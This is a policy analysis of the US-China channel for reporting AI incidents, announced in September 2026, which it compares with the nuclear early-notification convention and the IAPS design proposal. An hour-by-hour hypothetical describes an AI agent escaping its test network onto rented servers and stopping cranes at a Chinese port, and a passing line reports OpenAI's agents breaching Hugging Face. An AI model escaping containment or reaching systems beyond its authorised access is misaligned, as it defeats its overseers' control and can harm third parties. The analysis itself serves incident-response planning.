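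## The US-China channel for AI incidents

At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, without waiting for their companies to join a common scheme. The channel would carry notifications, like those for missile launches, rather than yearly reports.

### Two texts, two names

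The White House described the channel in one passage of a fact sheet dated 25 September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese version a day later in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists the channel seventh of eight items. China's State Council published the same wording.

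ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the White House and Chinese passages one after the other, and they match almost word for word. Each announces a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, then covers the channel in one sentence. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". The larger difference is that the American channel is for "SI incidents" and the Chinese one for "AI incidents".

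SI stands for super intelligence, Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text keeps the ordinary term. The difference is probably only one of vocabulary, but researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people at almost everything. An official who read the American text that way could decide that a failure in today's models did not qualify.

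Neither text defines an incident. Both are summaries of what the leaders agreed, not signed agreements, so the commitment is politically binding at most.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The idea goes back at least to the leaders' meeting in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced an AI dialogue between the two governments. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said talks on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups would probably begin within four to eight weeks. This account comes from *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh's preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

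On 20 September, Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Beijing had accepted by the end of the week.

The two governments seem to have agreed on the idea before they had a design. On 3 October, a week after the announcement, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington would propose. Trump was also lukewarm, having said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 2 October, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

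Bessent gave the fullest public description of the channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. If "its" refers to the country sending the alert, the US could use the channel to report that an American model is causing trouble in China, but not that criminals are misusing a Chinese model.

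Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and said that AI must remain under human control. It does not mention the channel. The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Trump did not define superintelligence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

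The practical details were still missing when the leaders met in Shenzhen. Bessent's speech had not given a start date or explained how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Neither government had published a response time. It is not publicly known whether anyone has used the channel, and a government that received a reassuring notice might see no reason to announce it.

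The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December show why the threshold matters. The flaws presumably affect Chinese networks too, but no model malfunctioned and nobody stole anything. Most definitions would not count the discovery as an incident, so an American official could reasonably conclude that the channel did not cover it.

### Early notification after Chernobyl

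The closest precedent for such a channel followed the Soviet government's failure to warn its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident. The reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. Soviet television reported an accident only that evening, after Swedish diplomats had asked questions. Other governments had lost nearly three days in which they could have told farmers to keep cows off contaminated grass.

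Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, forty years before China published its text on the AI channel. The United States and China are both parties to it. A state must notify others if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another country's radiological safety.

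The state must send the notice "forthwith", either directly to the countries that may be affected or through the agency. The notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident. The state then adds the assumed cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather, and any protective measures as it learns about them. Each member names a contact point that must be available at all hours.

An AI channel could copy most of this. If effects abroad triggered notification, officials would not have to argue over whether a model had malfunctioned or someone had misused it. However, governments have a reason to report nuclear accidents that they may lack for AI incidents. Neighbours will detect the radiation anyway, so a government gains little by staying silent and looks worse for it. Attacks by a runaway AI agent would leave traces in other countries' networks, but a theft of model weights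 might leave none.

A state may not report a nuclear accident even when other countries detect the fallout. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. French specialists traced it to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals, but Russia denied that its plants were the source. The amounts in Europe were harmless, so a government could have argued that the event fell below the Convention's threshold. Members of an AI channel limited to "serious" incidents could use the same argument to avoid reporting.

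### Unanswered calls

The United States and China already have direct lines, but sceptics point out that these have worked badly in crises. Karson and Koh note that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001.

The Defense Telephone Link, a separate line between the two militaries, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. China left it dormant in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and again in 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. China did not formally suspend the line either time, but after Pelosi's visit it cancelled several related military dialogues, which Karson and Koh think made the line unusable.

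These failures were serious, but most were refusals to talk. In 1999, a Chinese leader taking a call had to decide what to say to the government that had just bombed his country's embassy. A duty officer can accept a written notice and forward it to engineers even while leaders refuse to speak. Washington and Moscow still exchange written launch notices through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The AI channel would probably hold up better in a crisis if it prioritized written messages over calls.

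### The IAPS design

Karson and Koh think the existing US-China lines are a poor fit for AI incidents for reasons besides politics. In their view, the lines are too slow, the people at each end lack the expertise to judge what a technical failure means, and the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures.

The proposed alternative is a voluntary channel between the United States and China alone. The rationale is that the two countries lead in frontier AI and that a small group avoids competing agendas. The channel would carry only technical facts about incidents, leaving attribution, intelligence and wider disputes about AI to be handled elsewhere. The two governments would formally recognise the channel, provide for its renewal, and leave room to widen it later.

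The channel would cover dangers that both countries share, such as accidents, loss of control, and misuse or theft by third parties. Karson and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response, which leaves out slow problems such as a model's gradual decline. They would also exclude "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents". This exclusion is sensible but hard to apply in the first hours. If a thief copies an American model's weights, Chinese state hackers will be among the first suspects, and the company may need weeks to determine whether they were responsible. If the sender could wait for attribution, the notice would arrive too late to be useful.

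Under one proposal, the State Department, which already runs the US side of the link with Moscow, would run the American end with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the federal government's main contact with frontier developers and has agreements to test major companies' models before release. A joint "AI Risk Reduction Center" could have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes most of the country's AI rules and oversees security assessments of models before release. The Cyberspace Administration could also lead, which would connect the channel directly to technical staff.

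Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military links seem the most likely to be disrupted by politics. The record supports this only in part. After the Pelosi visit, China also suspended talks on climate change and drug trafficking, and the hotline that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 was not a military one. Civilian hosts may help, but a government can use any ministry to show anger.

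The design also has three tiers that determine when and how to use the channel. They build on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. For example, the tiers could be a routine weekly message, a notice within hours of a serious incident, and an open line while both countries deal with the same emergency.

Routine messages may matter more than they appear to, because they reveal when the channel has broken. Suppose that each month there is a 2% chance that an unnoticed change, such as an officer retiring or an address changing, breaks the channel. After two years without use, the chance that the channel is broken is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. A weekly test message would reveal the fault within days, and prompt repair would keep the chance of a broken channel on any given day well under 1%.

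The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another think tank, also stresses routine contact. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for "a habit of talking" between the two capitals. IST runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflicts or stopping them from escalating.

### An escaped agent, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing how well an unreleased AI agent finds weaknesses in the software that runs ports. On a Friday evening, its engineers discover that the agent has left the test network and is running on rented servers. The US-China channel exists, and both ends have staff on duty.

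| Hour | Washington | Beijing | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fri 20:00 | Sat 09:00 | Engineers find the escape and shut down the servers they can identify |
| 2 | Fri 22:00 | Sat 11:00 | Logs show that the agent has reached the crane software at a Chinese port. The company calls CAISI |
| 3 | Fri 23:00 | Sat 12:00 | CAISI alerts the State Department's duty officer, and they draft a notice |
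| 4 | Sat 00:00 | Sat 13:00 | Cranes at the port stop. Nobody is hurt |
| 5 | Sat 01:00 | Sat 14:00 | The port tells the Cyberspace Administration that an attack is coming from American servers |
| 6 | Sat 02:00 | Sat 15:00 | The American notice arrives. It describes an escaped agent, still running, with no known injuries |
| 7 | Sat 03:00 | Sat 16:00 | The Chinese duty officer confirms receipt and asks how to recognise the agent's traffic |
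| 9 | Sat 05:00 | Sat 18:00 | The company supplies server addresses and a traffic pattern, and Chinese ports start blocking them |
| 24 | Sat 20:00 | Sun 09:00 | The State Department sends an update: all known copies stopped, cause still unknown |

The channel matters most between hours 5 and 6. At 14:00 in Beijing, officials know only that commands from the United States have stopped a Chinese port. An hour later they have another explanation and a contact who can answer questions.

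That gap would be much longer if a cabinet secretary had to approve the notice and didn't see it until nine on Saturday morning. Chinese officials would then have only evidence of an attack for eight hours. The Defense Telephone Link would be slower still because it requires 48 hours' notice. If the Americans asked for a call at hour 3, it couldn't take place until midday on Monday in Beijing. The duty officer therefore needs advance authority to send a first notice without clearance. Some of these notices will be wrong, but the officer can correct them in an update.

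The other weak point is the company's phone call at hour 2. California's law would not require the company to report the escape, because nobody has died or been injured. The engineers call because they have worked with CAISI and know someone there. If the company's lawyers wanted to wait until Monday, the US government would learn about the incident from the Chinese government.

### Leverage

If the United States values the channel, China can threaten to withhold its participation. Karson and Koh accept that China may demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements, but they argue that neither government will use the channel as leverage if both fear AI accidents about equally. They see signs of such fear in both countries. Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model appears to have prompted a shift in Washington that led to an executive order on overseeing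 frontier models. Xi has warned of "technological loss of control", and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

Shared fear of an incident is a weak guarantee that the channel will last. Both militaries wanted to avoid a collision near Taiwan in 2022, and China still let the military line go quiet. The channel is more likely to last if notices benefit the sender, as seems to have happened with missile launch notices. In the port example, the notice clears the US government of suspicion, so Washington would want to send it even if Beijing never sent one back. Reporting stolen weights embarrasses the sender and brings it little benefit. If relations worsened, notices of thefts would probably stop well before notices of accidents that looked like attacks.

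Keeping chips out of the talks removes an obvious bargaining tool, but chips remain a source of tension. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting that left the chip dispute unresolved.

### False notices and suspicious silence

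A government could also use the channel to disguise an attack as an accident. For example, its hackers could attack a port, and its diplomats could then report that a runaway AI agent was responsible. The more often this happens, the less credible a notice is.

Suppose Chinese officials believe that, of every 100 intrusions like the one at the port, 20 are accidents and 80 are deliberate. In a channel that works well, the United States reports 90% of the accidents and sends a false notice in 10% of the deliberate cases. That makes 18 true notices and 8 false ones, so an intrusion that comes with a notice has a 69% chance (18 / 26) of being an accident. The other 74 intrusions come without a notice, and only 2 of them are accidents, so the chance that one of these is an accident is 3%.

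| | Chance of an accident if a notice arrives | Chance of an accident if none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The channel works well | 69% | 3% |
| Half of deliberate attacks come with a false notice | 31% | 5% |
| The government hears of only half the accidents in time | 53% | 13% |

The main deterrent against false notices is that they quickly damage the channel's credibility. If Washington lies once to cover an intrusion, Beijing is less likely to believe its next honest notice, perhaps when Washington most needs to be believed. The receiver can also check some of a notice's contents, and real server addresses and protective steps that work are much better evidence of honesty than an apology.

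The last column shows a drawback that advocates seldom mention. Once a channel exists, officials also draw conclusions from silence. In this example, Chinese officials would put the chance that an intrusion was an accident at 20% without a channel, but at 3% if they had a good one and heard nothing. If they overestimated how much Washington knows about its companies, they would treat a group of intrusions as near-certain attacks when about one in eight was really an accident.

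### Intelligence gathering

Every notice reveals something about its sender. Beijing learns from the port notice that an unreleased American model can break into industrial software, and that the company took hours to notice the model's escape. Either side could also use questions sent through the channel to probe for information. Karson and Koh's limit to technical facts helps, and so does a short form that leaves out the method. In the port example, Chinese engineers needed the server addresses, not an account of how the agent got in.

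The choice of the Cyberspace Administration as host raises a related worry because it is both a Communist Party organ and a state body. Karson and Koh recommend that it participate as a state body, which might matter for protocol but would not stop information from moving within the institution. American officials would have to write each notice assuming that Chinese intelligence will read it, and Chinese officials would presumably expect American intelligence to read theirs.

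### What governments know about their own companies

A government cannot pass on what its companies have not told it, and this may limit the channel more than mistrust does. Karson and Koh acknowledge that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped, and that the resulting lack of information could itself cause misunderstanding. For example, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below California's reporting threshold. CAISI's agreements cover testing before release, which gives the US government a contact in each large company but no way to monitor their systems in real time.

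Beijing might never learn of a different kind of incident, in which an agent misbehaves inside a Chinese laboratory without damaging a network or producing illegal content. Its existing rules cover other cases. Network operators must report attacks within hours, so Beijing would hear quickly if an AI agent attacked a port or a bank, and the Cyberspace Administration examines models before release.

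Karson and Koh argue that the two governments should start anyway, because a channel takes time to negotiate and costs little, and they can improve domestic reporting meanwhile. This is persuasive for accidents that reach other countries, since victims and network operators will report some of these even if the developer doesn't. It is less persuasive for a near miss inside a company, where the developer may be the only witness. Trump's voluntary accord with the leaders of six large technology companies, announced by the start of October, could include a promise to call CAISI within a few hours of an incident. Without such a promise, the channel could fail to carry reports of the most dangerous events.

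### Whether other countries should join

Karson and Koh have good reasons to begin with two members. Connecting every pair of countries directly takes one line for two countries and 45 for ten, and each new member is another government that might leak a notice. China also seems more willing to make a mutual commitment with a single partner, as its launch notification agreement with Russia suggests.

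AI incidents can affect countries outside a US-China channel. If the escaped agent had also halted cranes in Rotterdam, the company would have had two days to tell the European Commission under the EU's Code of Practice. The Dutch government would have heard nothing through the channel, even though Chinese ports were already blocking the agent. The nuclear convention avoids this by having the state where the accident happened notify every country that may be affected, and by using the International Atomic Energy Agency as a hub. AI has no comparable agency that both Washington and Beijing trust, and creating one would take far longer than opening a line between the two governments.

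The two governments could instead promise that whichever of them sends a notice through the channel will also warn any other country whose systems the incident has reached. The warning could be shorter than the notice, giving protective steps and a contact but no details about the model. Those countries would get most of the benefit without joining, though they would have no say over what counts as an incident.
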